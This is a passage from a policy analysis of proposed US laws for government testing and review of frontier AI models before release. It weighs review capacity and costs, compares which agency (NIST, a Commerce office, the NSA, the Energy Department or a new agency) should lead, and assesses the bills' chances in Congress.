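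Capacity is a more serious difficulty. If five developers each released four models a year, a compulsory system would need 20 reviews a year. If each model then had three substantial updates, the total would rise to 80. Even if each review took only 30 days, six or seven would be open at any time. At the estimated $874,000 each, the 80 reviews would cost about $70 million a year and occupy roughly 130 full-time testers. The numbers of models and updates are assumptions, but they show that the workload depends heavily on how the law defines a "substantial modification".

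An underfunded compulsory review could be worse than a voluntary one. If models could not be released without approval, a backlog would delay defenders' access to them. If models could be released once a deadline passed, the public might believe the government had examined models that nobody had looked at.

A legal veto would also make it easier for a president to favor one company's model over another's, as the Center for American Progress fears. Written findings, short deadlines and judicial review reduce the risk, but they don't help much if a company is afraid to sue.

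Congress could require access without requiring approval. Every developer above a public threshold would have to notify the government and hand over the model for a fixed period. The developer could then release the model unless a senior official issued an emergency order. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains the compulsory test, and the FRONTIER Act contains the emergency order with a hearing. Combining them would close the main gap in the voluntary system.

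### Which agency should lead?

The table compares five possible homes. Its entries are judgments, and a good director or a bad budget could change several of them.

| | NIST | Separate Commerce office | NSA | Energy Department | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Testing models | Whatever it inherits from CAISI | Hacking | Nuclear weapons, other sciences, supercomputing | None at first |
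| Clearances | Some staff | Few at first | Standard | Common in the weapons laboratories | Slow to obtain |
| Openness | Good by tradition, poor since June | Could be good, through public rules | Poor | Mixed | Depends on the statute |
| Companies' trust | High | Lower, because it could punish them | Mixed, and low abroad | Moderate | Unknown |
| Conflict with other missions | Small within NIST | Promoting trade | Espionage | Developing and using AI | None |
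| Exposure to political pressure | High | High | Considerable, and hard to see | Moderate | Depends on protection from dismissal |

#### NIST

NIST already has the testers and the agreements. Developers can speak freely to it because it doesn't regulate them, and it has long published its methods. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would create a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

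But the removal of Collin Burns and the halt in publishing show how little protection NIST gives CAISI. According to the LessWrong post, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, has also left. If Congress gave NIST the power to block a model's release, NIST might lose the trust it relies on for its other work, such as encryption standards.

#### A separate Commerce office

An office outside NIST could enforce rules without damaging NIST's reputation, and its head would report directly to the Secretary. It could also take over CAISI's staff and agreements, as the Great American AI Act draft proposed, whereas the FRONTIER Act's office would start from almost nothing.

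The office would also belong to a department whose main job is to help American companies sell their products. Transformer notes that this could conflict with keeping AI safe. Chip exports show the tension. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then.

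#### The NSA

The NSA is the best examiner available for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack, since the agency understands attackers and has staff with security clearances.

It would be a much worse public authority because it can rarely explain its decisions, may want the same models for spying, and has no special claim to expertise in biology, which Gottheimer's bill would require it to judge. Outside assessors would help. The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan for federally funded research centers to FedRAMP, in which independent assessors examine cloud services before cleared agencies make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, with advice from the NSA and CISA.

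#### The Energy Department

The Energy Department has weapons scientists, supercomputers and decades of experience keeping nuclear secrets while working with universities and companies. It would be a natural choice if Congress worried more about weapons than hacking.

However, the department is building its own AI programs and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. It might hesitate to delay a model that its scientists were waiting to use. Moving CAISI's work there could also interrupt reviews for months, and some of its testers might not follow. Some lawmakers have also discussed the Defense and State departments. State has expertise in diplomacy but would contribute little to technical testing.

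#### A new agency

A new agency would not also have to promote products or break into foreign networks. Congress could give its leaders fixed terms and its examiners higher pay. The idea of a new agency has support on the left. Crowell & Moring describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place to protect the public. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has proposed an independent AI safety agency.

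Such an agency would need offices and secure computers, and would have to make several hundred decisions about procedure, before it could test anything. It would recruit from the same small group of specialists as CAISI, the NSA and private auditors. Its independence might also be fragile, since Trump has dismissed commissioners whom Congress meant to protect from dismissal.

Congress could give one office the job of testing models and another the power to block their release. For the next few years, the most practical arrangement is probably for CAISI to lead the tests under a statute, while the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories do the classified parts. A separate, Senate-confirmed official at Commerce could issue emergency orders. This would let CAISI keep its good relations with developers and make one named person responsible for any decision to block a model.

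### The outlook

Bills that don't pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will expire. The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties but has made little progress. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). No vote appears to have followed.

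Any AI law passed before January will most likely be part of the annual defense policy bill, because Congress nearly always passes that bill. But the AI provisions under discussion in November were about chips. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding export restrictions, and none of the bills they list for inclusion would create a review of models. The AI Security and Innovation Act might be small and popular enough to add at the last minute, since the House Science Committee approved it unanimously, but there is no public sign that anyone is trying to add it.

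Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would still need four Republican senators. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

Trump signed an order that rejects mandatory licensing, so he would probably veto a bill requiring reviews unless an incident changed his mind. He has less reason to oppose a law that makes CAISI permanent, since his budget would more than double the center's funding. Over the next two years, the most likely result is that reviews will stay voluntary and CAISI will get a statute and more money.

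Some Democrats want a stronger law. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Lieu plans to keep pressing for the AI Kill Switch Act, and Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The new majority includes people who want to ban superintelligence and others who mainly want better audits, so it may struggle to agree on one bill.

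Committees will also compete for jurisdiction over AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Without a panel, a bill that combined CAISI's testing, the NSA's reviews and CISA's shutdown orders might have to pass through the Science, Energy and Commerce, Intelligence and Homeland Security committees. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, could help coordinate the committees, but it can't send a bill to the floor.

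States could add to the pressure on Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and the FRONTIER Act's summary names California, New York and Illinois as states with closely related measures on frontier AI. Companies that dislike following several sets of state rules may accept a stricter federal law if it replaces them. Trahan's rewrite would give companies less relief from state rules than the original bill, so it could lose some of the Republican votes it needs.
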